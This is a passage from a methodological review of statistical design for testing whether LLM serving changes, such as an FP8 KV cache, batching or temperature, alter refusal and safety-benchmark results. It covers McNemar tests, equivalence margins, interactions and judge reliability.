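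Larger fractions of the full design can separate more effects. In a "resolution V" design, no main effect or two-way interaction is aliased with another, although each may still be aliased with interactions among three or more factors. A researcher who chooses such a design assumes that those higher-order interactions are small. That assumption would be wrong in the bottom row of the first table, where only family B at batch 32 is affected.

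The pilot instead uses a star design. The baseline at its centre has a batch size of 1, prefix caching and speculative decoding off, and a temperature of zero. Each of the other six serving states changes one factor from that baseline: batch 8, batch 32, prefix caching on, speculative decoding on, temperature 0.7 and temperature 1.0. The researcher runs all seven states with both caches, which gives 14 cells in 7 pairs for each model and prompt set. Unlike the one-at-a-time plan, the star includes the FP8 cache at batch 32, so the researcher can test whether Δ changes with batch size.

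| Design for the five factors | Configurations per model | Cache effect at each batch size | Cache effect at batch 32 and temperature 1.0 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 8 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Star | 14 | Measured | Not measured |
| Fractional factorial | Depends on the fraction | Measured, apart from any aliases | Depends on the fraction |
| Full factorial | 72 | Measured | Measured |

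Kadadekar, in *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6*, which draws together seven studies including a larger run of the same star, explains the choice by the need for matched pairs. The two configurations in each pair should differ only in the cache, and no two configurations in the four-row example above meet that condition. But a fractional design can keep the pairs if a researcher picks a fraction of the 36 serving states and runs both caches in each. It would also include some states in which several factors differ from the baseline at once. The star still takes less compute and is easier to read.

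### Where the star has no data

In every state of the star except the baseline, exactly one serving factor is off its baseline level. If an FP8 cache is harmless at batch 32 and harmless at temperature 1.0, but costs 6 points when both apply, the star records a zero for each and never runs the state where the loss occurs. Anyone who uses the star to predict Δ for that state has to assume that the two shifts add up:

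Δ(32, 1.0) ≈ Δ(baseline) + [Δ(32) − Δ(baseline)] + [Δ(1.0) − Δ(baseline)]

The one-at-a-time plan makes the same kind of assumption about the safe rates. The star makes it one level up, about the cache's effect.

Kadadekar states that the star design does not measure joint effects of two serving factors. The synthesis corrects an earlier description of the design as "resolution V", which would have implied that it did. Yet it also advises operators that they can enable FP8 across batch sizes of 1, 8 and 32, prefix caching on and off, and temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0 without retesting each configuration. The star design tested six of these 18 combinations, and a launch failure prevented the speculative-decoding pair from running.

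The missing combinations include common deployments, such as a busy chatbot, which typically runs large batches with prefix caching on and a temperature above zero. It therefore differs from the baseline in three ways at once. A pair of cells at batch 32, with prefix caching on and a temperature of 1.0, would add only two configurations to the 14. If Δ there matched the sum of the separate shifts, the assumption would be far more credible, although one pair can't rule out two joint effects that cancel.

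### Counting flips in matched pairs

For each model, prompt set and serving state, the researcher sorts the matched pairs into a 2×2 table. In *Technical Report 152 (v1, local pilot)*, Qwen2.5-3B produced these counts on XSTest over the six serving states that ran:

| | Safe with FP8 | Unsafe with FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe with 16-bit | a = 434 | b = 13 |
| Unsafe with 16-bit | c = 3 | d = 89 |

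"Unsafe" on XSTest means the wrong response for the prompt, which in this study was usually a refusal to answer something harmless. With *n* pairs in all,

Δ = (c − b) / n = (3 − 13) / 539 = −1.9 percentage points

McNemar's test uses only the 16 discordant pairs. If the cache made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact form of the test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. That probability is about 0.02 for a split of 13 to 3. It is 0.25 for 3 to 0, the most lopsided split in any single state of the pilot, because three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time.

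The coin-toss calculation assumes that the flips are independent, which is doubtful here. The six serving states share the same prompts, so one borderline prompt can contribute up to six flips. If two or three prompts account for most of the 13 flips, the evidence is much weaker than a probability of 0.02 suggests. Analyzing a single state avoids this problem because each prompt appears only once, but it leaves out most of the flips.

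To combine many tables into one figure, a researcher can pool the discordant pairs. The pilot uses the matched-pairs form of the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio:

pooled ratio = (Σb + 0.5) / (Σc + 0.5)

The added halves keep the ratio finite when there are no flips in one direction. Across all its models and prompt sets, the pilot counted 17 flips towards unsafe and 6 towards safe, so the ratio is 17.5 / 6.5, or 2.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.09 to 6.62. The ratio compares the two directions of flips and does not mean that FP8 made unsafe answers 2.69 times as common. The 23 flips occurred among 7,010 pairs, and the safe rate fell by 0.16 percentage points. The same flips among only 50 pairs would give the same ratio, so it is uninformative without Δ. The interval also treats the flips as independent, which makes it too narrow if prompts repeat.

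Pooling can also hide the difference that the factorial design was meant to reveal. In the larger run, the overall ratio of 1.88 combines 3.88 for the Qwen models, 0.48 for the Llama models and 0.13 for Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft.

The usual odds-ratio formula for two independent groups, (a × d) / (b × c), is wrong for matched pairs. On the table above, it gives (434 × 89) / (13 × 3), or about 990, while the matched-pairs formula gives 3.9. The first result is so large because the formula measures how strongly the two answers to a prompt agree, and they nearly always do. Kadadekar made this mistake in the first analysis of an earlier FP8 study and got a ratio of 3,411.5 from data that showed no effect. The error came to light because the figure was implausibly large, and the corrected ratio was 0.81.

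### Testing the interaction itself

To claim that an effect is confined to one model family, a researcher has to test the difference between the families. Running McNemar's test separately in each family does not do this. Suppose family B has 14 flips towards unsafe and 3 towards safe, while family A has 12 and 5. The p-values are 0.013 for B and 0.14 for A, so the effect is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only in B, even though the families differ by just two flips in each direction.

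The pilot has no such test. Its measure of interaction is the spread of the Δ values across cells, the largest minus the smallest, which was 4.42 points. A cell is one combination of model, prompt set and serving state. With about 90 usable XSTest prompts per cell, one flip moves Δ by 1.1 points, so the whole spread comes from one flip towards safe in one cell and three towards unsafe in another. The spread also mixes differences between families with differences between serving states. In the first table of invented results, an effect confined to family B produces a spread of 3 points with no serving interaction.

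To test for the interaction directly, the researcher records whether the FP8 cache changed each prompt's label at batch 32 and at batch 1, then subtracts the second change from the first. The average of these differences is the interaction for that model. To get a confidence interval, the researcher repeatedly draws new samples of prompts from the original list and recomputes the average each time. All of a prompt's answers stay together in this resampling, so that ten answers to one question don't count as ten independent results. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) uses this method to compare sampling settings on 50 items per task.

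With more factors, a logistic regression can handle everything at once. Let *x* be 1 for the FP8 cache, *f* be 1 for family B, and *k* be 1 for batch 32, with each variable 0 otherwise. If *p* is the probability of a safe answer, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂f + β₃k + β₄xf + β₅xk + β₆fk + β₇xfk

With this coding, β₁ is the effect of FP8 in family A at batch 1. If both families start from the same safe rate and batch size has no effect of its own, each of the three invented patterns appears in a single coefficient. A loss in B at both batch sizes makes β₄ negative, a loss in both families at batch 32 makes β₅ negative, and a loss in B at batch 32 alone makes β₇ negative.

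The regression must also allow for repeated prompts, so Gringras clusters the standard errors by test case, which treats all answers to the same case as related. To test whether the scaffolds affect models differently, Gringras specifies 15 interaction terms, one for each pairing of the three scaffolds with five of the models. The sixth model is the reference.

Another approach gives each repeated unit its own random intercept, a baseline that the regression estimates from the data. *Compress and Forget* (2026) does this in a study of memory rather than safety. It first compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of each model at the difficulty level where a difference would be easiest to detect. Because that choice depended on the results, it then fits one regression to all the difficulty levels, with a term for whether compression hurts performance more as the task gets harder. A serving study could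 use the same approach with batch size or context length in place of difficulty.

Logistic regression cannot give finite estimates of its coefficients when a group of cells contains no unsafe answers. The pilot produced such data because its models refused every harmful prompt under both caches. A researcher then has to use a corrected version of the regression or work with Δ directly.

### Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale

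Suppose a serving change raises the rate of unsafe answers from 1% to 2% in family A and from 10% to 20% in family B. In percentage points, B's rise is ten times as large, so the serving change and the family interact. As a ratio, both rates double, so there is no interaction. On the odds scale that logistic regression uses, the odds of an unsafe answer rise by a factor of 2.02 in A and 2.25 in B, which is a slight interaction. All three descriptions are correct, so a claim that a change "affects only family B" or "affects all families equally" is incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

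Percentage points are usually the right choice for deciding whether to deploy a model, because they reflect how many more unsafe answers users will receive. In a million requests, the change adds 10,000 unsafe answers in family A and 100,000 in family B. Ratios may be more useful for studying the cause. If the FP8 cache flips a fixed share of borderline prompts, a family with ten times as many borderline prompts will have ten times as many flips, even though the cache acts the same way in both families.

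Starting levels can create an apparent family difference in real data too. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) gave five models the same 300 harmful requests in seven forms and compared each altered form with the original by McNemar's test. Gemma 2 9B complied with 12.00% of the original requests but only 0.33% in one altered form, a significant drop. None of the changes in the two Llama models was significant. But Llama 3.1 8B complied with only two of the 300 original requests (0.67%), so it had almost no room to fall. The tests can't distinguish a model unaffected by the altered wording from one whose compliance was already near zero.

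The exception is when a change makes one model safer and another less safe. The change and the model then interact on every scale, because converting points to ratios or odds never turns a rise into a fall. For example, Gringras found that one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

### What a few families can show about the rest

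If a study asks only about the families it tests, family is a fixed factor, and the study can answer the question with enough prompts. If those families represent a larger population, including models that nobody has tested yet, family is a random factor. Researchers then need to estimate how much Δ varies from one family to the next, which requires testing more families because adding prompts helps little.

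With three families, the second kind of conclusion is very weak. If a serving change harmed 63% of all families, there would still be a 5% chance that three families picked at random were all unaffected. So if three families show no effect, a researcher can only say with 95% confidence that the change harms fewer than about 63% of families. If eleven families show no effect, the figure drops to 24%. These figures also assume random selection, but researchers choose popular open models that fit on their hardware, or models they already suspect are affected. Kadadekar kept Qwen in the star study partly because an earlier experiment had produced its one borderline result there. That was a sensible way to look for an effect, but it makes Qwen a poor basis for estimating how common the effect is.

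Model families differ in how they respond to serving changes. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compressed the KV caches of eleven models to low bit-widths. The precision at which refusals collapsed varied by four bits between families, and no single bit-width was safe for all eleven models. This compression is more aggressive than FP8, so the result doesn't predict how FP8 will affect refusals, but it is a reason not to assume that an untested family will behave like the tested ones.

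*Compress and Forget* includes a random intercept for each model in its regression, which lets models start from different levels but assumes that the change has the same effect in all of them. To generalise to new families, a regression also needs a random slope, which lets that effect vary, but three families are far too few to estimate how much it varies.

Two model families usually differ in architecture, training data and safety training, and often in available sizes. Kadadekar chose Llama, Qwen and Phi because their developers trained them independently and in different ways, so an effect that appears in all three probably comes from the serving change rather than from one developer's methods. But an effect that appears only in Qwen could come from its safety training, its cache layout, or something else that Llama and Phi lack.

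Comparing models of equal size removes one of these differences. The star includes 3-billion-parameter models from both Llama and Qwen, so size alone can't explain a contrast between those two. Phi-3 appears in only one size, so the effect of its family can't be separated from that of its size. To isolate safety training, a researcher could train one base model in two different ways and test both versions with and without the FP8 cache. Different starting error rates are another possible explanation. In the pilot, the two Qwen models gave the wrong response to 21% and 17% of XSTest prompts under both caches, against 12% for the Llama model. The Qwen models may simply have more borderline prompts, where a small numerical change can alter the response.

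### No effect, located effect or interaction?

Kadadekar sets out three hypotheses for a serving change:

- **No effect.** The change does not alter refusals by more than 3 percentage points in either direction.
- **Located effect.** It alters them in one identifiable place, such as a model family, part of a prompt set or a range of temperatures, without a general dependence on serving conditions.
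- **Interaction.** The effect depends on serving factors such as batch size, context length or concurrency, so no single certificate can cover all configurations.

The scheme helps an operator decide what to do next. An operator can note a located effect in a certificate as applying to one family, but an interaction means testing each configuration separately. According to the synthesis, the effect in the star study was located, a slight increase in over-refusal in Qwen models.

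The categories overlap, however. An effect that appears only above temperature zero could count as located, but it is also a serving interaction because temperature is a serving factor. An effect confined to family B at batch 32 fits both categories too, since it occurs in one identifiable place and depends on load. An operator who recorded it only as a family B effect would not know that a test on a lightly loaded server can't detect it. None of the three hypotheses covers a uniform effect, such as FP8 lowering scores by 5 points in every family and serving state, although that result would be the easiest to transfer.

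If every Δ(m, s) lies within the margin, the change has no effect that matters. If some values lie outside it, the next step is to compare serving states within each model. An effect that stays about the same across those states is a model effect, or a general effect if all the models share it, and one that varies with the state is a serving interaction.

The margin also needs to apply to all three categories. The synthesis defines "no effect" as a change of no more than 3 points, but then rejects that hypothesis because of an over-refusal effect it estimates at less than 1 point. The pooled flips lean towards unsafe by more than chance would explain, so the effect may well be real, but it is small enough to count as no effect under the synthesis's own definition.

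## How much evidence does a finding of no difference need?

Suppose a model refuses all 100 harmful prompts in a test with a 16-bit cache, but only 95 of them with an FP8 cache. Five responses changed from refusals to answers and none changed the other way, so McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A tester could truthfully report no significant change in refusals, even though the model now answers 5% of the harmful prompts it used to refuse. With fewer than six changed responses, the test can't reach significance at that threshold, even if they all change in the same direction.

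A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a harmful one. When Kadadekar varied which requests shared a batch, the tests found no overall effect on refusals, but they could reliably detect only changes of 4.7 percentage points or more. Even a very high p-value doesn't show that there is no difference. In the comparison of 15 models, the type of safety training showed no association with how often refusals flipped (p = 0.94), but Kadadekar declined to call the types equivalent because 15 models leave too much uncertainty.

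### Testing for equivalence

To show that a result transfers, a tester has to rule out the changes that would matter. The tester fixes a margin *m* in advance, the largest change that would be acceptable, and then tries to reject two hypotheses:

- Δ ≤ −m, meaning the model became less safe by at least the margin
- Δ ≥ +m, meaning it became safer by at least the margin

A tester who can reject, each at the 5% level, both the hypothesis that the change Δ is −m or lower and the hypothesis that it is +m or higher can conclude that the change is smaller than the margin m. This is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which drug companies use to show that a generic medicine acts like the original. Kadadekar uses it with a margin of 3 points in *Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6*. The tester checks whether the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because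 each test leaves 5% in one tail.

For matched pairs with *b* flips towards unsafe and *c* towards safe,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

90% interval = Δ ± 1.645 × standard error

The flip counts below come from *Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6 — Extended Appendices*. All three rows compare a 16-bit cache with an FP8 cache in one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The intervals follow from the formula.

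| Prompts | Pairs | To unsafe | To safe | Δ (points) | 90% interval | McNemar p | Within ±3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, temperature 0 | 403 | 7 | 4 | −0.7 | −2.1 to +0.6 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Mixed safety tasks, temperature 0 | 518 | 45 | 35 | −1.9 | −4.8 to +0.9 | 0.31 | Inconclusive |
| XSTest, temperature 0.7 | About 403 | 10 | 1 | −2.2 | −3.6 to −0.9 | 0.01 | Inconclusive |

On XSTest at temperature 0, the standard error is 0.82 points, so the interval extends 1.35 points either side of −0.7 and stays inside the margin. The mixed tasks produced 80 flips, which raises the standard error to 1.72 points, and the interval runs past −3. Neither difference is significant, but only the XSTest result shows equivalence. The mixed-task result leaves open both no change and a loss of more than 4 points, and only more prompts could settle it. (In its own equivalence test, the appendix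 puts the mixed-task drop at 3.09 points, a figure the flip counts do not reproduce, and also fails to establish equivalence.)

At temperature 0.7, the change is significantly different from zero but may still be smaller than 3 points. In Rane's experiment, one method of speculative decoding raised accuracy by 0.42 points, with a 90% interval from 0.12 to 0.73. That interval excludes zero but lies well inside Rane's one-point margin.

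The choice of interval can decide whether a close case passes. TOST at the 5% level requires only a 90% interval, but Kadadekar uses the stricter 95% interval. For the same Qwen model at batch size 32, Kadadekar recorded the result as inconclusive because the 95% interval reached −3.05. The result would pass with the 90% interval, which stops at about −2.8.

### What a 3-point margin allows

With 400 harmful prompts, a model in a new configuration could answer six requests it used to refuse, refuse none it used to answer, and still pass a 3-point equivalence test. It could pass even if all six requests concerned the same kind of weapon, because the test measures only the average change across prompts.

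Kadadekar applies the same 3-point margin to over-refusal and to harmful compliance. The margin seems reasonable for over-refusal, where it allows at most three more harmless requests in a hundred to be refused, but it is far too wide for rare and serious failures. For example, a model that gives usable help with 1 in 1,000 requests to make a pathogen could start helping with 30 in 1,000, a thirtyfold increase, and still be within the margin.

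A better way to choose a margin is to divide the number of extra failures the operator would tolerate by the number of dangerous requests the service expects. An operator who expects 10,000 dangerous requests a month and would tolerate one extra failure in that time needs a margin of 0.01 percentage points. Only a loss of safety matters here, so the tester can drop the test for improvement and check just the lower end of the interval.

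### When no prompt flips

If each prompt independently flips with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no flips in *n* prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest flip rate that the result leaves plausible:

upper 95% limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

| Independent prompts, none flipped | Upper 95% limit on the flip rate |
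|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,380 | 0.09% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Rane reports the 0.09% limit for the serving changes that reproduced all 3,380 answers exactly. The operator with a margin of 0.01 percentage points would need about 30,000 prompts without a flip, many times more than the standard safety sets contain.

Bootstrap intervals overstate certainty when no flips are observed. They come from repeatedly resampling the observed data, so no resample contains a flip either, and the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.00. *Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6 — Extended Appendices* reports such intervals for seven of twelve FP8 comparisons and counts all seven as equivalent within 1 point. Three of the seven used JailbreakBench's 100 prompts, too few for zero flips to rule out a rate of 2%. The other four used 311 to 383 prompts each, which is enough to support the claim, though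 only barely for the three on StrongREJECT.

The limit also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests the claim covers. Researchers instead write test prompts to cover chosen topics. Attackers choose prompts because they work, so even 30,000 tests without a failure would not put an upper limit on an attacker's success rate.

### Counting the same prompts again

In the larger star study, Kadadekar compared the two caches on 8,976 pairs of answers to harmful prompts and found no flips. Dividing 3 by 8,976 gives an upper limit of 0.03%. But the pairs come from only about 300 distinct prompts, each run through five models in six serving states. A prompt that is too blatant to flip in one state is probably too blatant in the others, so the repeats add much less information than new prompts would.

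A standard correction for repeated measurements is

effective sample = total pairs / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where *k* is the number of times each prompt appears and ρ is the correlation between its results. For one model in the star study, 300 prompts in six states make 1,800 pairs. If the repeats were independent (ρ = 0), the upper limit would be 0.17%. With ρ = 0.5, the effective sample is 514 and the limit 0.6%. If each prompt always behaved the same way in every state (ρ = 1), the sample would be the original 300 and the limit 1%. A tester can't estimate ρ from data without flips, so the cautious choice is to count distinct prompts.

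Repeating a test sometimes adds no evidence about whether a difference exists. Kadadekar's tests of speculative decoding include 24,036 answers generated with two random seeds at temperature 0, where the seed has no role. As expected, the two sets of 12,018 answers matched byte for byte. The match confirms that the server's output is reproducible, but the second set adds no information about the effect of speculative decoding.

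### Why interactions need four times the data

Each pair gets a score of −1 if it flips towards unsafe, +1 if it flips towards safe and 0 if it stays the same. Δ is the average score. If the scores have variance σ², the average over *N* independent pairs has variance σ²/N.

To find out whether Δ differs between a quiet and a busy server, the tester splits the pairs into two halves. Each half has N/2 pairs, so its Δ has variance 2σ²/N. The variances of independent estimates add when the tester subtracts one from the other:

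variance of the difference = 2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N

This is four times the variance of the pooled effect, so the standard error doubles. Detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many pairs, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

For example, suppose 3% of pairs flip, close to the rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B on XSTest. Then σ² is about 0.03. For an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point change at the 5% level, the tester needs

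n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.03 / 0.01² ≈ 2,350

independent pairs. For an equivalence test, the numbers in the bracket become 1.645 and 1.28, assuming the true change is zero, and the margin replaces the 0.01.

| Aim, with an 80% chance of success | Pairs for one overall effect | Total pairs for a difference between two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 1-point change | 2,350 | 9,400 |
| Show that the change is within ±3 points | 290 | 1,140 |
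| Show that the change is within ±1 point | 2,570 | 10,300 |

XSTest has only 450 prompts, but the tester can run the same ones on both servers. If a prompt tends to flip the same way on both, subtracting one server's result from the other's cancels its influence, and the variance falls to 4σ²(1 − ρ)/N. Reusing prompts therefore does little to improve an estimate of the average effect but can reduce the number of responses needed to measure an interaction.

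These numbers depend heavily on the flip rate. *Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6 — Extended Appendices* puts the smallest detectable change in the twelve FP8 comparisons at 14 to 28 points, which would make the comparisons almost useless. Those figures match 2.8/√n, a formula that is correct only if every pair flips. With 350 prompts and a 1% flip rate, the same calculation gives a smallest detectable change of about 1.5 points.

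### Models that refuse everything

Every model in the larger star study refused every harmful prompt with both caches. This is good news about those prompts, but it gives little information about how close the models came to complying, a problem statisticians call a ceiling effect. A refusal that leads compliance by five logits gets the same label as one that leads by 0.02. If an FP8 cache cut the lead from five logits to one, no prompt would flip, but a jailbreak that takes away another two logits would start to work.

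The choice of prompts can create a ceiling effect. In an earlier FP8 study that used nearly all of HarmBench's 400 text prompts, Llama 3.2 3B answered 82% safely with the 16-bit cache. In the star study, which used about 100 HarmBench prompts, the same model scored 100%. Either the smaller set left out the prompts the model had failed, or the labelling changed. Either way, the later test lost the prompts most likely to show a cache effect.

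A tester can avoid the ceiling by adding jailbreaks that succeed perhaps a third of the time, or by recording the model's scores for refusing and complying as well as the final label. XSTest's harmless prompts avoid it when testing for over-refusal because the models answer some and decline others. These prompts can't replace difficult harmful ones, since a model could become more cautious about harmless questions and also easier to jailbreak.

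### Many cells, tested separately or together

The larger star study has 120 cells. Testing each at the 5% level would produce up to six false alarms on average if the cache changed nothing. Kadadekar uses the Holm correction to account for this. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, the next smallest with 0.05/119, and so on, stopping at the first that misses its threshold. The smallest p-value was 0.0117, so no cell was significant after the correction.

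This is weak reassurance because a cell needs at least 13 flips in one direction and none in the other to get a p-value below 0.0004. On 400 prompts, that is a change of more than 3 points, so the correction made it almost impossible for a change smaller than the margin to be significant in any cell. The equivalence tests are more useful. Kadadekar counts 117 cells as equivalent within 3 points and three as inconclusive, all three for Qwen2.5-1.5B on XSTest. However, many of the 117 are harmful-prompt cells with the zero-width intervals described above.

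Equivalence tests need a correction for multiple comparisons when a tester certifies whichever cells pass, because each bad cell has a separate chance, of up to 5%, of passing by luck. If 20 cells had changes exactly at the margin, about one would pass. A tester who will claim transfer only if every cell passes needs no correction, because a false claim would require every bad cell to pass, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

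Pooling can reveal a tendency in one direction that is too small to show in any one cell. Across the 120 cells, 87 pairs flipped towards unsafe and 46 towards safe. If the flips were independent, a split that uneven would have a p-value of about 0.0004. But each prompt ran in six states, so the flips aren't independent. In the extreme case where every flipping prompt flipped in all six, there would be only about 22 independent flips, split roughly 14 to 8, and the p-value would be about 0.29. The correct p-value lies between these two, and resampling whole prompts would estimate it.

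The pooled count also doesn't show that the Qwen models differ in the opposite direction from the rest, so its overall direction is wrong for three of the five models. Before relying on a pooled figure, a tester should check whether the individual models all differ in the same direction.

### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations assume the labels are correct, but most labels come from automated judges. A judge that mislabels answers at random creates flips where the model's behaviour has not changed. Suppose half the answers change wording between two configurations, and the judge gets 5% of labels wrong. Each reworded pair then has a 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% chance of a false flip, so nearly 5% of all pairs flip because of judge error alone. When Kadadekar read 63 candidate flips by hand, only 17 were real.

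False flips in both directions roughly cancel in the average, but judge errors also shrink real changes. If a judge catches 80% of unsafe answers and correctly passes 90% of safe ones, then

measured change = (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) × true change = 0.7 × true change

and a true loss of 4 points appears as 2.8. With enough prompts, the configuration would pass a 3-point equivalence test that it should fail. An unreliable judge thus biases the test towards finding no difference, the opposite of what a safety evaluator would want.

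Missing labels can have a similar effect. In the FP8 study with twelve comparisons, only 3,537 of 3,789 possible pairs had a usable label under both caches. The 252 missing pairs outnumber the 27 observed flips by nine to one, and the answers that judges can't classify are probably more ambiguous than average.

To find out how far judges can be trusted, Kadadekar relabelled 13,724 answers from an earlier FP8 study with several judges. Two were general-purpose language models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both produced a usable label for 12,809 answers and agreed on 84.8% of them. Judges who labelled at random, but used each label as often as these two did, would have agreed on 50.8%. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond that level:

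κ = (0.848 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508) = 0.69

Kadadekar accepts a single judge only if κ is at least 0.70 and requires a majority vote between 0.40 and 0.70. This pair fell just short of 0.70. These cut-offs are conventions, and the 1,949 answers on which the judges disagreed matter more, because serving changes often flip far fewer than 15% of labels.

ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, which Google and Meta trained to detect harmful content, disagreed with both general judges more often than chance would predict (κ between −0.13 and −0.26). Kadadekar's explanation is that the general judges assess whether the answer refuses, while the specialist models assess the harm in the prompt and answer together. If someone asks for bomb instructions and the model refuses, a general judge labels the answer safe, but a specialist model may flag the exchange because of the request.

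That explanation is plausible, but the two specialists also agreed only weakly with each other (κ = 0.21), and nearly half the answers came from tests of social bias and truthfulness, where refusal is not the main issue. People would have to label a sample of the disputed answers to confirm the explanation. Either way, combining the specialists' and general judges' labels in one vote would mix two different measurements.

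Agreement also depends on the prompts. On the four standard sets, the two general judges reached κ = 0.83. On XSTest, where most of the FP8 flips occurred, they disagreed on about 9% of answers, while the cache flipped fewer than 3% of labels in each of the three models. On StrongREJECT, they agreed on 99.9% of answers, but κ was −0.0005 because nearly every answer was a refusal, so they would be expected to agree about as often by chance.

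The first version of the agreement analysis shows how easily a labelling error can go unnoticed. It included only answers that GPT-4o had also labelled, which cut the sample from 13,724 to about 100 and produced κ = 0.88, high enough to approve a single judge. Kadadekar caught the mistake because κ for another pair of judges was now 0.81, up from 0.43 in an earlier analysis of the same data.

Judges can share the same mistakes, so neither a high κ nor a majority vote proves that their labels are right. For a serving comparison, the most efficient check is to have people read every flipped pair without knowing which configuration produced which answer. This removes false flips. To look for real flips that the judge missed, the reviewers also need to read a random sample of pairs whose wording changed but whose labels did not.

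## Do batch size and concurrency change refusals?

Running a prompt in a batch instead of alone can change whether a small model refuses it, but rarely does. In the largest test so far, which pooled 15 models, batching changed 0.75% of safety labels. In the one experiment dedicated to concurrency, raising it changed no refusals of plain harmful requests. But the server answered requests one at a time, so the experiment tested the effect of making requests wait rather than the effect of batching them.

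Almost all of this evidence comes from one independent researcher, Kadadekar, whose *Edge LLM Inference Under Real-World Constraints* lists the research programme's self-published reports, several of them under the name Banterhearts Research Lab. The main exception is the May 2026 paired-testing paper, which combines four batch studies and was accepted by a workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Most of the models have 1 to 4 billion parameters.

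### Three models, alone and in batches

Kadadekar first ran Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B in vLLM with 16-bit weights at temperature zero. Each model answered the same prompts alone and in batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The safety prompts were plain harmful requests (AdvBench), jailbreaks, questions that invite a stereotype (BBQ), and questions that invite a common misconception (TruthfulQA). Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science were the capability control. If batching disturbed all answers equally, answers in both groups would flip at about the same rate.

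Kadadekar found flips in 0.51% of the safety comparisons and 0.14% of the capability comparisons. In a rerun on 187 prompts per model, chosen because they were borderline, the rates were 1.68% (27 of 1,605) and 0.42% (5 of 1,200). *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), which describes the rerun, concludes that batching slightly reduces safety in particular and that the flips lean towards unsafe answers.

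The labels behind these figures came from software that searches for refusal phrases. At first it recognised "I can't" only with a straight apostrophe, so it counted refusals with a curly one as compliance, which created five false flips. Kadadekar then read 63 candidate flips and confirmed 17. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words. Scaling the automated rate down accordingly gives a true flip rate of about 0.16%, or roughly one prompt in 600. That is almost the same as the capability rate, so the software may have produced much of the gap between safety and capability. The software can mistake a reworded refusal for compliance but is much less likely to misread a multiple-choice letter. Only one person reviewed the flips, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have disagreed.

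Few of the flips involved refusals. After the apostrophe correction, 44 candidates remained in the original data: 16 on TruthfulQA, 16 on BBQ and 12 on jailbreaks. None was a plain harmful request. In the borderline rerun, only about 5 of the 27 safety flips were on jailbreaks, and again none was on AdvBench.

The comparison also depends on how a researcher classifies TruthfulQA. The technical reports count it as a safety test, but the workshop paper's appendix lists it as a capability control. Counting it as a capability control in the rerun changes the rates from 1.68% and 0.42% to about 1.2% and 1.1%, which removes nearly all of the fourfold gap.

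Kadadekar created these batches by sending several requests at once, so the server could have split them up. As a check, Kadadekar also sent two of the models lists of prompts in single calls, which force the server to batch them. This produced flips in 0.80% of safety comparisons, and the two methods agreed on 99.4% of prompts. High agreement was expected, though, because two sets of flips this small would agree on about 98.7% of prompts even if they had none in common.

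### Fifteen models

Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026) describes the same test on more models, first a core group of seven and then eight chosen to balance the types of safety training.

| Models | Safety labels flipped | Capability labels flipped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core group of seven | 0.63% | 0.47% | 1.36 |
| Eight added later | 0.85% | 1.09% | 0.78 |
| All 15 | 0.75% | 0.80% | 0.94 |

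The three-model study's claim that safety labels flip more often than capability labels does not hold in general. It held in the core group, which includes the original three models, but safety labels flipped less often than capability labels in the eight models added later. Even in the core group, the higher safety rate depends on TruthfulQA, which supplied about 47 of the group's 104 safety flips. If TruthfulQA is counted as a capability benchmark, the rates are about 0.39% for safety and 0.67% for capability. On AdvBench and the jailbreaks together, where the labels are closest to actual refusals, the flip rate was about 0.57%.

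The flip rate ranged from zero for TinyLlama 1.1B to 2.39% for Phi-2, an older Microsoft model, so no model's average safe rate across the batch sizes can have shifted by more than 2.39 points. Across all 15 models, 159 of roughly 35,000 comparisons flipped towards safe and 81 towards unsafe, which raised the safe rate by only about 0.2 points. For these small models, an average safety score measured one prompt at a time was therefore a good guide to the score in batches.

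Some models may have flipped little because they refused few prompts to begin with. SmolLM2 1.7B refused only 25 prompts when it answered alone. Kadadekar also ran three models with 7.2 to 14.8 billion parameters but left them out of the pool, so the 15-model figures don't cover models of that size.

Larger batches did not cause more flips. In the core group, 0.58% of safety labels flipped at batch sizes of 2, 8, 16 and 32, and 0.85% at 4. About 12% of answers changed wording at every size. Qwen2.5 1.5B's flip rate stayed between 0.85% and 1.07% in the larger test, although its flips had seemed to rise with batch size in the borderline rerun, from one prompt at batch 2 to four at batch 32. A tester who can't reproduce a busy server's exact load can therefore estimate how often labels flip with almost any batch size above one, though the prompts that flip can differ between batch sizes.

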